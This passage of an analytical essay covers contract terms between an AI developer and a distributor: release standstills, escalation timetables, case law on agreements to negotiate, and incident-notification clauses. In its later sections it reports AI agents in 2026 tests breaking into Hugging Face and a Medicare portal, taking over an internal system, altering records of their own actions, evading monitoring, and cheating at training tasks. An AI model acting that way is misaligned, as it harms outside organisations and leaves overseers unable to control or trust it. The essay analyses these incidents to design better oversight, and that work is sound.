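The outsiders would still have to keep D's secrets. P's staff also need to know they won't be blamed for an honest mistake. Apple's contract with its manufacturer SCI, which Gilson and colleagues also studied, let Apple terminate immediately if SCI materially breached its duty of confidentiality. If P faced a similar threat, one of its engineers might decide not to ask the biologist.

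Amendment is an easier way out for D, since P also wants to sell the model. If "the parties may amend this agreement in writing", two sales managers could waive the last three tests by email in launch week. The contract should take that power away from anyone with a sales target:

> Only the safety committees of both boards, acting together, may amend or waive this clause. They must give written reasons. A change takes effect after 30 days and does not apply to a model already under review.

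Crescent and Kelun's joint committee similarly cannot amend their agreement or excuse either company from complying with it. D and P could still agree at the highest level to delete the whole clause, much as Microsoft and OpenAI removed most of the AGI panel's role.

### What does silence mean?

Companies miss deadlines, and people go on holiday. If the contract doesn't say what follows, D will claim that P's silence was consent and P will claim that it was a refusal. D and P could settle this for each point in the timetable:

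| Point | What has not happened | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 0 | D has not delivered everything in Annex B | The clock does not start, and D cannot release the model |
| Days 14 and 30 | D has not delivered the test results | The next stage waits, but day 65 does not move |
| Day 45 | One side's committee members have not voted | Their silence counts as disagreement, and the dispute goes to the executives |
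| Days 50 and 55 | The executives or safety committees have not agreed | The dispute moves up automatically the next day |
| During days 56–65 | P has not sent its case to the expert | The expert decides on D's evidence |
| Day 65 | The expert has not decided | The review ends in refusal, and D may resubmit the model |

The last row contains the most important choice in the timetable. Under deemed approval, the lack of a decision counts as approval, so D could release the model on day 66. This protects D from a partner that stalls, but it also lets D benefit from any delay, including its own. D could obtain approval by answering the expert's questions slowly enough.

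Under deemed refusal, P's silence counts as a no, so P could now gain by ignoring the review until D offered it a better price. The timetable reduces this risk because P's silence only escalates the dispute, and the expert can approve the model without hearing from P, so D may still be able to launch.

A mistaken release is also harder to recover from than a mistaken refusal. If D is wrongly refused, it loses some weeks of revenue and can try again, but if it wrongly publishes a model's weights, it can't get the copies back. So deemed refusal is the better rule for releases, and deemed approval is good enough for small matters such as minor updates, to which P has five days to object.

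Crescent and Kelun's contract makes a similar distinction. When Crescent applies to the FDA to sell a drug, the contract treats the application as accepted for review after 60 days if the agency has not refused it in writing, but treats the drug as approved only when the FDA approves it. The joint committee's minutes also count as approved unless a member objects in time. Warner-Lambert and Ligand instead agreed that silence would end their project, which stopped after a 15-month first research phase unless Warner-Lambert had given at least a month's written notice that it wanted to continue.

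D and P's timetable allows 45 days for review and 20 for escalation, which uses up all 65 days before the long-stop date. If the expert needs even one more day, the release is refused automatically, without anyone having decided to refuse it. D and P could let the expert extend the long-stop date once, by five days. D would probably ask for this, since the refusal would hurt D most.

### Who gets the last word?

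Drug companies that develop a product together often face the same problem, and many use a joint steering committee. The companies usually start with equal votes. Warner-Lambert and Ligand each appointed three members and required unanimity. In Vitae Pharmaceuticals' agreements, reproduced in the clause database Law Insider, each company's representatives share one vote, so neither company can win by bringing more people. Crescent and Kelun's committee can't act unless at least one person from each side takes part.

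Equal votes produce deadlocks, which the contract has to provide for. Under another clause on Law Insider, if the members don't all agree, the committee "shall take no action on the matter at issue". As with OpenAI's SSC, a deadlock under that rule would hold back a launch only if D needed the committee's approval.

When the committee deadlocks, the dispute usually goes to senior people. One contract in Law Insider's *Decisions of the JSC*, made by the biotechnology company Magainin, gives the committee 15 days to reach consensus before the matter goes to the two chief executives or their nominees. Warner-Lambert and Ligand sent disputes to Ligand's chief executive and the president of Warner-Lambert's research division. If those two could not resolve a dispute, either company could go to court.

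Gilson and colleagues think managers feel more pressure from the prospect of explaining a failure to their bosses than from the threat of a lawsuit. That pressure helps when the committee is arguing about which compound to study. In a safety review, it may lead a junior tester at P who has found something odd on day 40 to drop the objection instead of taking it to an executive who has already announced the launch. D and P should therefore let any committee member escalate a dispute without a manager's permission.

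Some companies avoid a permanent deadlock by dividing the final say. A document that the US competition regulator, the FTC, has published describes equal control, with a few exceptions where one party has "a final decisive vote", as "a classic collaboration". The companies can divide those exceptions in several ways:

- **By territory.** Crescent and Kelun each have the last word on the development plan for their own part of the world. The public copy leaves out a limit on this right.
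- **By stage.** Warner-Lambert and Ligand decided jointly during research. Warner-Lambert then had "sole discretion" over which products to develop and sell, since it was paying for the expensive trials.
- **By subject.** In wording that seems to come from a contract between Ambit and Astellas, in Law Insider's *Common use of Decision Making Clause in Contracts*, some disputes go to expedited arbitration. Astellas decides others "in its reasonable discretion", taking Ambit's legitimate business concerns into account.

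Dividing control of an AI model by territory works poorly, because someone in one country can often use a model released in another. Letting D make the final decision at the last stage would defeat the purpose of the review. D and P could instead divide decisions by subject. The expert would decide whether D had completed the tests, whether the results were within the limits, and whether P had shown a risk that the tests missed. Once the expert or the committee had approved the model, D would choose the launch date and price, and P would decide how to sell it to its own customers.

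D might still use its control of the launch date to declare the tests finished. A clause from an agreement between Yarrow and GenSci, in Law Insider's *Limitations on Decision-Making Sample Clauses*, would prevent this. The company with the final say cannot decide on its own that it has met its obligations or that the other company has breached the contract. Under the same clause, the committee's approval does not count as a party's approval, so D could not treat a vote on the test results as P's consent to some other change.

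Some partnership terms would be dangerous in a release review. BioNTech and Bristol Myers Squibb agreed in 2025 that if one of them declines to help pay for a new drug trial, the other may run it at its own cost, with their joint development committee overseeing the work. If D and P adopted this rule, D could release a dangerous model alone after P refused to distribute it.

It may also help to keep sales staff out of safety review meetings. According to Seton Hall Law School's teaching materials on drug partnerships, companies may use one steering committee or several with different functions, such as development and manufacturing. D and P could have one committee for safety and another for the launch.

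### Can an expert decide in ten days?

D and P should set the acceptable level of danger in Annex A, before either of them knows which level would help it. An expert could answer "Did the model exceed limit 4 with its safeguards switched on?" fairly quickly. The question "Is the model safe?" would take much longer to answer and would leave the expert to choose how much danger is acceptable.

They should also choose the expert when they sign the contract. The American Arbitration Association's *Model 3-Member Life Sciences Dispute Review Board Clause* (2026) gives each side ten days to submit a memorandum of up to ten pages, which would use up D and P's entire final stage. If the expert received the test results on day 31, D and P could send their memoranda on day 57 and leave the expert eight days to decide. In a related model agreement from the Association, the parties accept in advance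 that the people they appoint are qualified, which removes one thing they might argue about on day 56.

The association's boards only make recommendations, and either party can reject a recommendation and go to arbitration. D and P would have to state in their contract that their expert's decision is binding, and a court might or might not hold them to it. The standstill should continue during any challenge. Otherwise, if the expert ruled against D, D could immediately file a claim and release the model while the claim was pending.

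### Can companies agree on a process when they can't specify the result?

D and P can't list everything that an untrained model might do, so much of their clause describes how they will find out. Gilson and colleagues, who are law professors, studied companies with a similar problem. In several industries, manufacturers were buying parts that they had once made themselves. Standard economic theory had predicted instead that a company that relied on another's fast-changing technology would buy the other company. Otherwise, the supplier could raise the price once its customer had built a factory around the supplier's parts.

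Gilson and colleagues use three contracts to explain how this could work. Deere's agreement with Stanadyne, a parts supplier, set up a programme through which the companies could learn about each other's abilities, but did not oblige Deere to buy anything. Apple sold a computer factory to SCI and agreed to buy from SCI for three years, while the two met every quarter to look for savings. Warner-Lambert and Ligand's contract set up their joint committee to decide which research to pursue. All three contracts bound the companies to share information and work through disagreements, even though nobody could yet describe the eventual product.

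On this account, cooperation discourages cheating because the longer two companies work together, the more each knows about the other's skills and habits, and the more it would lose by starting again with someone else. Senior managers, whom Gilson and colleagues call "referees", also help because they can often tell an honest disagreement from an attempt to gain an advantage.

This fits D and P's testing stages quite well. Suppose P's tester asks on day 10 for a test outside Annex A. D doesn't know whether the tester has seen something worrying or P wants bargaining leverage. If the two teams have worked together for two years, D can probably guess, and D's executive can ask P's executive. Bozovic and Hadfield, who study innovative companies' contracts, expect fewer business relationships to rest on trust and repeated dealings when firms work in large networks. But there are few leading AI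 developers, so their distributors may get to know them unusually well.

The account fits the release decision less well. If Deere and Stanadyne design a bad part, both lose customers. If D and P release a dangerous model, much of the harm may fall on people who never dealt with either company. The prospect of losing the partnership discourages D from cheating P, but it also discourages P from refusing D's model. Two companies that know and trust each other could therefore work well together and still release a dangerous model.

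Disagreements about design also tend to be resolved faster than disagreements about the risk of a disaster. If a valve is badly designed, it will leak in the next prototype. But suppose D puts the chance of a disaster in the first year at 1 in 1,000, while P puts it at 1 in 20. A year without a disaster has a probability of 99.9 percent on D's estimate and 95 percent on P's, so they would learn very little from such a year about who was right.

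Gilson and colleagues expect this kind of bargaining to produce efficient decisions only if both sides have the same information and neither is too tempted to bluff. Annex B would give P much of D's information. But two companies can read the same results and still disagree about how much risk to accept, and another meeting may not resolve that disagreement.

Gilson and colleagues argue that once the joint work is over and one company must decide whether to go ahead, the contract should state who has that right rather than rely on cooperation. Under its contract with Ligand, Warner-Lambert could drop a promising compound, but Ligand could then usually develop it and look for another partner. This made it harder for Warner-Lambert to pretend to be disappointed and demand lower royalties.

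The same right would be a serious mistake for D and P, because D could take a model to another distributor after P had refused it on safety grounds. If Ligand took a compound elsewhere, its new partner would still need the FDA's approval before selling the drug, but American law has no general approval requirement for AI models. The promise not to release the model must therefore stay in force after P refuses, and even after P leaves the partnership.

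Strict terms can discourage cooperation. Gilson and colleagues call the effect complex, but they cite experiments in which people cooperated less once their whole relationship was subject to formal enforcement. The experiments involved individuals, and the three contracts illustrate the theory without proving it. Still, if any conversation could end up in a lawsuit, D's engineers might send P only what Annex B lists. D and P could attach firm consequences to things that are easy to verify, such as a missing test or an early release, and let their engineers discuss odd results without lawyers present.

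## Will courts hold the parties to an escalation clause?

English courts will usually enforce an escalation clause if it sets out definite steps and a definite end. But most such clauses only stop a party from suing too early, not from releasing a product. If D and P's contract had an escalation clause but no standstill, D could release the model on day 47, while the executives were still arguing, and P might have to wait until day 65 to sue.

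In *Cable & Wireless Plc v IBM United Kingdom Ltd*, Colman (2002) considered a typical clause. It sent any dispute between the telecoms company and IBM first to each side's project executive and then up through two more levels of management, each of which had to meet within five working days. With some exceptions, neither company could "initiate any legal action" until this process had finished. The clause did not restrict what either company did with its products in the meantime.

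Some contracts also require the parties to keep performing during a dispute. In *Ohpen Operations UK Ltd v Invesco Fund Managers Ltd* (O'Farrell 2019), the software company had promised to "continue to provide the Services" during any dispute. If P made the same promise, it might have to distribute D's new model while arguing that the model was unsafe, unless the contract also made approval a condition of P's duty to distribute.

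### When is a promise to talk binding?

The starting point in English law is a case about a failed business sale. In 1987 Mr and Mrs Miles agreed in principle to sell their photographic processing company and its premises to the Walford brothers for £2 million. They promised to stop dealing with other buyers if the Walfords produced a letter from their bank, which the Walfords did. The Mileses then sold for the same price to a company connected with their auditors. The Walfords, who valued the business at about £3 million, sued for the difference and argued that the Mileses had also impliedly promised to keep negotiating in good faith.

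The Walfords lost in *Walford v Miles* (1992), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Lord Ackner said that negotiators are entitled to walk away, or threaten to, in the hope of a better offer, and that a court could not decide whether someone had a "proper reason" for leaving. The Mileses' promise not to deal with other buyers, known as a lock-out, also failed because it had no end date. It could have been binding if it had lasted for a fixed period. The Walfords kept £700 for wasted expenses.

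Both rules still apply, according to the law firm Freeths' guide *Agreements to agree & lock-out agreements (exclusivity agreements)*. P should therefore probably ask D for a promise not to launch, because a promise to negotiate in good faith about the launch date might not be enforceable. D could object that the standstill in their contract has no fixed period, since it lasts until someone approves the model in writing, which might never happen. That objection would probably fail. O'Farrell quotes an earlier judgment on promises not to start proceedings until a given event, where the question was whether a court could tell if and when the event had happened, and a court can tell whether someone has signed an approval.

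Promises to talk can bind too if they describe what the parties have to do. In the IBM case, Cable & Wireless claimed up to £45 million over IBM's charges. The contract required the companies to attempt a procedure recommended by the Centre for Dispute Resolution (CEDR), a mediation organisation, if their executives couldn't settle a dispute. Cable & Wireless refused and went to court. Colman said that a bare promise to "attempt in good faith" to settle would not have been enforceable. But CEDR had published a model procedure, so a judge could check whether a company had helped to appoint a mediator, sent in its documents and turned up to the first meeting. Colman put the lawsuit on hold until the companies had tried the procedure.

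An escalation clause that sets a deadline can still be too vague to enforce. In *Sul América Cia Nacional de Seguros SA v Enesa Engenharia SA* (2012), the insurers of a Brazilian hydroelectric project and the companies they insured had agreed to seek mediation before arbitration, in which privately chosen arbitrators decide the case instead of a judge. Either side could go to arbitration after 90 days, but they had not named a mediator, organisation or procedure for the mediation. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Moore-Bick had "little doubt" that the parties meant the mediation clause to be enforceable, but he held that it was too uncertain to bind them.

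Two years later, in *Emirates Trading Agency LLC v Prime Mineral Exports Private Limited*, Teare (2014) held that an even vaguer-sounding clause was binding. A buyer of iron ore had failed to collect most of what it had ordered, and the seller claimed about $45 million. Their contract required them to try "friendly discussion" first and allowed arbitration if they found no solution for four continuous weeks. The judge distinguished *Walford* because the parties already had a contract, the talks were about a dispute under it, and there was a time limit. Friendly discussions also don't need a mediator, so the clause left nothing to be agreed.

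The buyer had argued that the arbitrators had no power to hear the claim because the discussions had not lasted four weeks. Teare read the clause as allowing discussions that lasted only a day, as long as four weeks then passed without a solution. The seller had complied, because the companies had met several times and it had waited months before going to arbitration. His reading also stops a company that owes money from putting off arbitration indefinitely by continuing to talk.

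P should be careful about relying on this case. Teare was a trial judge, and Building Law Monthly's *Time limited obligation to seek to resolve a dispute by friendly discussions* notes that he followed Commonwealth decisions over the more orthodox English approach. He has some support from a higher court. According to the National Law Review, the Court of Appeal suggested in 2005 that a duty to negotiate in good faith is likely to be enforceable if it is part of a complete contract. But D and P can avoid the argument by describing the steps properly.

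Ohpen and Invesco had done that. Ohpen was building an online investment platform for Invesco. Invesco ended the contract after delays, and Ohpen sued for £4.7 million. The contract sent disputes during development to named people, then to the two executive committees, then to mediation under CEDR's model procedure, and then to court. O'Farrell paused the lawsuit so that the parties could mediate. She also held that the clause survived the end of the contract, so P could not escape a similar clause by leaving the partnership.

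Her judgment and the cases before it suggest four requirements:

- The wording is mandatory. The parties "shall" or "will" take the steps, and must do so before they sue. The contract doesn't have to use the words "condition precedent".
- The process is defined, so that a court can identify the least that each party has to do.
- The parties can complete it without agreeing anything else. If they need a mediator or an expert, the contract provides a way to choose and pay one.
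- A court can tell when the process has ended.

### Do American and Singaporean courts agree?

Singapore's courts are more willing to enforce promises to negotiate, but they can be very strict about the steps. In *International Research Corp v Lufthansa Systems* (2013), the contract required disputes to go through a series of committees before arbitration. The companies had held several meetings, and the trial judge found this sufficient. The Court of Appeal agreed that such a clause can be binding, but found that the companies had not complied because the meetings were not those of the committees named in the contract. It held that the arbitrators therefore had no power to decide the dispute.

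On that approach, a long phone call between D's and P's chief executives would not replace a meeting of their boards' safety committees, even if it covered everything the committees would have discussed. The contract could let each party appoint a substitute of equal rank, as the contract between Cable & Wireless and IBM did.

American courts don't all follow the same rule. The Walfords relied on a 1986 federal appeals decision that enforced an agreement to negotiate in good faith, but Lord Ackner thought the court had confused negotiating in good faith with using best endeavours. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, also enforces express promises to negotiate in good faith, and the leading case there is *SIGA Technologies v PharmAthene* (2013).

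PharmAthene lent money to SIGA, which owned an experimental smallpox drug. They agreed that if their planned merger fell through, they would negotiate a licence in good faith along the lines of an attached term sheet marked non-binding. The merger failed, the drug's prospects improved, and SIGA demanded far better terms. The Delaware Supreme Court held that SIGA had acted in bad faith. It also allowed PharmAthene to seek the profits it would have expected from the licence, if the companies would have reached agreement without that bad faith. PharmAthene later won about $113 million before interest.

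This could help P if the contract attached a list of extra safeguards and D promised to negotiate in good faith on the basis of that list. If D then refused to discuss anything on the list because a rival had just launched, P might have a good claim in Delaware and a doubtful one in England. But D would not have to postpone the release in either place, because it would have promised only to negotiate.

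### What happens if a party skips a step?

The most common result in an English court is a stay, which pauses the lawsuit while the parties finish the process. Ohpen sued in April 2019, and O'Farrell stayed the case from 28 October to 9 December, after the companies had set out their arguments in writing. Colman made his order in October 2002, and the mediation took place that December and failed, according to a later judgment published by The National Archives. Neither delay was long for a lawsuit about money already lost. For P, even a six-week pause could be too long, because D could release the model and sign up most of its customers in that time.

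Courts have some discretion. Colman said a company would need a strong reason to escape a process it had agreed to, but a judge might decline to send companies to mediation if mediation would be completely hopeless. P could argue that discussing whether to release a model has little point once the model is public. D could answer that they can still discuss withdrawing it.

If D refused to meet P's executives at all, P could also claim damages, on Teare's reasoning, for the loss of a chance, meaning the value of whatever the meeting might have achieved. P would have to show that its executives had a real prospect of persuading D to delay, and then put a price on the delay. Proving that D had broken a standstill would be much easier.

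A skipped step can also cost a party its right to arbitrate. In *Kemiron Atlantic v Aguakem International* (2002), a contract between two chemical companies provided for mediation at either side's request, followed by arbitration if either side gave notice. Kemiron went straight to court, and Aguakem asked the judge to pause the case for arbitration. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused because neither company had asked for mediation, so the duty to arbitrate had never arisen. D might want to keep a safety dispute in private arbitration, and could lose that option if the process depended on a request nobody made. D and P's timetable avoids this problem because its steps are automatic.

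### Why did an English court leave the matter to the arbitrators?

If the contract provides for arbitration, someone has to decide whether a party started it too early. SL Mining began arbitration against Sierra Leone after the government suspended its mining licence, which the government later cancelled. Sierra Leone asked the English High Court to overturn the arbitrators' decision to hear the case, arguing that the licence's negotiation period had not ended when the arbitration began.

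The court refused in February 2021. WilmerHale's *Republic of Sierra Leone v SL Mining Ltd* (2021) explains that the court distinguished jurisdiction (whether arbitrators can hear a claim) from admissibility (whether the claim is ready to be heard). Sierra Leone had agreed to arbitrate this kind of dispute, so its complaint was only about timing. Clifford Chance's *Compliance with preconditions to arbitration a matter of admissibility, not jurisdiction* (2021) concludes that arbitrators in London have exclusive authority over such complaints. K&L Gates' *English Court Dismisses Jurisdiction Challenge to ICC Arbitration Award* (2021) reports that the court also found that Sierra Leone had given up its rights under the clause.

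This approach makes practical sense. If a claim is a few weeks early, arbitrators can pause it until the waiting period ends. A court that cancelled their decision two years later would make the parties start again because of a waiting period that had long since passed.

Suppose P began arbitration in London on day 60, five days before the end of the process. D could ask the arbitrators to wait, but if it lost, it could not normally have a court throw out the result because P started early. D would have a better chance in Singapore because of the *Lufthansa* decision. The US Supreme Court took a view closer to the English one in *BG Group v Argentina* (2014), which makes it less certain how far American courts should still follow *Kemiron*. Academic writers mostly favour the English approach while the cases remain divided, according to NYU Law's *Finding a 'cat's chance in hell'*. D and P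 could agree in advance that a missed step never affects the arbitrators' power to decide.

### Which version would help P?

The simplest version D might offer is:

> The parties will consult each other about safety concerns before release.

This clause probably fails the English test. The word "will" is mandatory, but nobody could say who has to consult, for how long, or when they have finished. D could email P on Friday afternoon, read the reply and release the model that evening. Even Teare's more generous approach depended partly on a time limit, and this clause has none. Its one advantage for P is that it doesn't delay a lawsuit, but P would still need another promise that D had broken.

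A more serious-looking version is:

> Before a party starts any legal proceedings about a release, the parties' senior executives will try in good faith for 20 days to resolve the disagreement.

The time limit and the link to legal proceedings make this clause much more likely to bind. D might argue that "senior executives" is too vague, but a court could probably tell whether each company had sent someone senior. The clause leaves P worse off, however, because P now has to wait 20 days before suing, while D doesn't have to wait before releasing. A distributor that accepted this clause because it sounded firmer than the first would gain a meeting but lose its quickest response to an early release.

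P needs something closer to this:

> On day 46 the dispute goes to D's chief operating officer and P's chief risk officer. If they have not signed a decision by day 50, it goes to both boards' safety committees. If the committees have not signed a decision by day 55, it goes to the expert named in Annex D, who will decide by day 65. The parties will share the expert's fee equally. D will not release the model unless one of these decision-makers approves it in writing. Neither party will start proceedings about the dispute before day 66, except to seek urgent relief.

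A court could apply this clause by checking dates and signatures. If an executive doesn't turn up, the dispute still moves on. The weakest point is the named expert, who might be ill or have started working for D. The clause should therefore name a replacement, or an organisation that will choose one within two days. Otherwise the parties would have to agree on a new expert while already in dispute.

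The promise not to release matters most to P, and it doesn't depend on the rest. P would want it to remain in force even if a judge decided that the steps for the safety committees were too vague to enforce. The contract should say that each promise remains binding even if another is unenforceable.

### Could D use the process to delay an urgent injunction?

A badly written escalation clause could leave P unable to enforce a standstill in time. Suppose D announces on Thursday, day 47, that it will release the model on Monday. P asks a court on Friday for an injunction. D's lawyers reply that the contract bans legal proceedings until day 66 and ask the judge to stay the case. If the judge hasn't ruled by Monday, D could release the model even if the court would eventually reject its argument.

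An English judge could still help P. In *Channel Tunnel Group v Balfour Beatty* (1993), the builders of the tunnel's cooling system had threatened to stop work over a payment dispute. Their contract sent disputes to a panel of experts and then to arbitrators in Brussels. The House of Lords held that English courts could order the builders to keep working in the meantime. But it declined to make the order, partly because doing so would have given the tunnel company most of what it wanted before the experts and arbitrators had considered the case. P shouldn't have to persuade a judge at short notice that its situation is different.

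The usual solution is a carve-out, an exception that lets either party seek urgent relief before the process ends. Either Cable & Wireless or IBM could sue early if it had reasonable cause to do so "to avoid damage to its business" or to protect a right of action. Colman thought this seemed designed for urgent injunctions. It would suit P less well, because P may worry mainly that strangers will use the model to make a weapon, and P's own business might benefit greatly from an early launch. P would have to rely on the ground of protecting a right of action.

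Ohpen and Invesco's version is more useful. It let either company bring "summary proceedings to procure or ensure performance of obligations", which would cover D's obligation not to release the model. But D could argue about "summary proceedings", since an English lawyer might take those words to mean a final judgment without a full trial. D and P could avoid both difficulties:

> At any time, either party may ask a court or an emergency arbitrator to enforce the standstill. That party need not complete any step in the timetable first or show that its own business would suffer. The review continues and the standstill remains in force while the request is pending.

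P should keep the reference to a court even if the contract sends everything else to arbitration, because appointing arbitrators can take weeks. English courts can make urgent orders in support of an arbitration when the arbitrators can't act in time.

The exception should cover only orders that enforce the standstill. If it covered any urgent request, D could also ask a judge on Friday to make P start distributing the model on Monday because every day of delay was costing D money.

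## How can a contract make the parties handle an incident together?

During a test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other companies. A standstill on release would not have protected Hugging Face, because the attack happened during testing and OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage.

D and P could cover such events with a joint incident clause. This would require each company to warn the other, stop the activity, keep the records, investigate, coordinate public statements and agree on when testing restarts. P would have to negotiate for this, because developers' standard terms have given customers very little protection. Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) examined the terms of five developers, all of which offered their models "as is" and excluded liability for most kinds of damage.

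### Would a 24-hour deadline have helped?

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. The company announced it on 16 July and told the police, but it did not know whose AI was responsible, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data were affected. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to look into their own tests. On 20 July they found evidence that OpenAI's agents were involved and informed Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's later technical report. The public announcement followed on 21 July.

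Notice took much longer in Australia. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found the breach through a review it began after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia, which runs the portal, until 10 September.

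Suppose each victim had had a contract that required notice within 24 or 72 hours of OpenAI becoming aware:

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI aware | 20 July | 12 August at the latest |
| Actual notice | 20 July | 10 September |
| Notice due under a 24-hour clause | 21 July | 13 August |
| Notice due under a 72-hour clause | 23 July | 15 August |

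OpenAI would have met either deadline in the Hugging Face case. In the Medicare case, either deadline would have brought the notice forward by about four weeks. Services Australia took the portal offline on the day its staff confirmed the flaw, so with that earlier notice it could probably have taken it offline in August.

Neither deadline would have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach. Services Australia might never have noticed it, as OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted at a parliamentary hearing. To shorten that period, a contract has to make the developer look:

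> Within 14 days of any test in which a Covered Model can act on a computer network, D will check the records for actions that D did not approve.

A check of the Medicare test would have been due by 2 July, nine days before the attack on Hugging Face. It might have missed the breach. Thorough checks are also expensive. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to review its past records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. D might therefore offer to check only a sample. P could accept that for ordinary tests but ask for a full check whenever D has switched off a model's safeguards.

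### When is a developer "aware"?

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. On-call staff traced it to agents in a security test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI's report says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the agents' communications at the time. If a contract's deadline runs from when "D becomes aware", D could argue that it did not know until its leaders did.

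When two drug companies sell the same medicine, they usually sign a pharmacovigilance agreement, which sets out how they will share reports of side effects. A doctor in Japan may tell one partner about a death that the other has to report to the US regulator. The agreement names the partner that keeps the central safety database, specifies which partner deals with each regulator, and sets deadlines for passing reports on.

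Those times have to fit within the legal deadlines. American rules give a company 15 calendar days to report a serious and unexpected reaction to a drug already on the market, and seven days for an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused in a clinical trial. A distributor that doesn't hold the drug's licence can meet its duty by passing the report to the licence holder within five days. Partners often agree on shorter periods, from 24 hours to a few days.

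Under European guidance, a drug company's reporting period begins when anyone on its staff, or a contractor, knows four things: an identifiable patient, an identifiable source, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. The company doesn't have to establish that the drug caused the reaction. It reports what it has and follows up later.

OpenAI did the opposite with Medicare. It spent the weeks before notice "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon later told the Australian hearing that OpenAI had learned to inform people "even with partial information". D and P could write that lesson down:

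> D is aware of an incident once any employee or contractor has evidence that one may have happened. Within 24 hours of becoming aware, D will tell P, and the owner of any outside system involved, which model it was, what it may have reached, and when. D will send updates every 72 hours.

The comparison with drugs has limits. Doctors and patients report side effects, so a drug company can't easily keep them to itself, whereas the only evidence of an AI incident may be in D's records. Regulators can also penalise a drug company for reporting late, which gives both partners a reason to keep to their agreement.

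### Who should receive the notice?

A 24-hour deadline would be of little use if D could meet it by emailing an unattended inbox, so the contract should name a duty officer for each company and require a phone call. OpenAI, for example, emailed Services Australia at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, using an address for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency looked at the message for almost 36 hours, according to government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email.

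OpenAI seems to have followed coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the custom for reporting software flaws. Under this custom, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero team normally gives 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University gives 45. OpenAI also did this in July, when it told a software supplier about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had found.

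The custom works well for a flaw that nobody has exploited. But OpenAI's agent had already been inside the Medicare portal. An email to a tip-off address about a "security vulnerability" looks much less urgent than a call from a company whose AI has just broken in. D and P should therefore require a separate incident notice, even when D also reports the flaw in the ordinary way.

### What counts as an incident?

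If an incident requires proven damage, D has nothing to report until it is too late for P to help. A wider definition would be:

> "Incident" means any event in which a Covered Model uses or changes a system in a way D did not approve, or evades D's monitoring. Attempts count, even if they fail or harm nobody.

This covers near misses such as the 27 June alert. It also covers what OpenAI calls the "wiki incident", in which its agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German site for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not disclosed the episode before outside researchers published it. Anyone may be able to edit a wiki, so a definition limited to "unauthorised access" could have missed the incident.

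The drawback is the number of reports. Models often cheat at tasks in training, and P can't read a thousand reports a day about agents that looked up an answer. D could put minor events in a weekly log and notify P within 24 hours whenever a model acts, or tries to act, outside its test environment, including elsewhere on D's own network. The agents had already done so by 27 June, so a partner of OpenAI with this clause would have heard by 28 June. The partner might have agreed to let the test continue, but it would have had 13 days before the attack to ask questions.

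### Do the law's deadlines cover the same ground?

California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, both set reporting deadlines. They mostly allow more time than D and P's clause, and the reports go to officials:

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, to California's Office of Emergency Services |
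| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days from awareness |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days from awareness |
| EU code | Death | 10 days from awareness |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days from awareness |

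Reports under the EU code go to the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains. Even if the Medicare breach had counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, OpenAI would have reported it to European officials, not to the Australian government.

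SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, since some agents altered records of their own actions, but the Medicare breach probably would not.

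The contract should therefore add to the statutory duties without replacing them. It should also bar D from delaying a report to a regulator while D waits for P's comments.

### Who owed what to the victims?

OpenAI has not announced any agreement that gave Hugging Face or Services Australia a say over its tests. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so Hugging Face might argue that the agents broke its terms of use. It could also rely on general computer intrusion law. But neither the terms nor the law would necessarily have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face within a set time.

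Services Australia also had no legal power in late 2025 to make outside organisations tell it about breaches involving the credentials it issues, according to an audit reported in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The audit found that the agency had itself reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator at least 50 days after learning of them. OpenAI's four-week delay was too long, but slow reporting is common where nobody enforces a deadline. The Australian government is now considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome.

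D's promise to warn outsiders would partly fill this gap, because P could enforce it even though the victim had not signed the contract. The contract could also let any organisation whose system D's model enters enforce the promise directly. D would probably resist if that made it liable for damages, but it might accept a right limited to prompt notice and copies of the relevant records.

### What if a contractor runs the test?

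In May 2026 Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, ran exercises that it meant to keep offline, but a configuration error left them connected to the internet. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google then entered real organisations' systems, in several cases apparently mistaking them for part of the exercise. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers in late July and said that all four companies' cases were the same issue.

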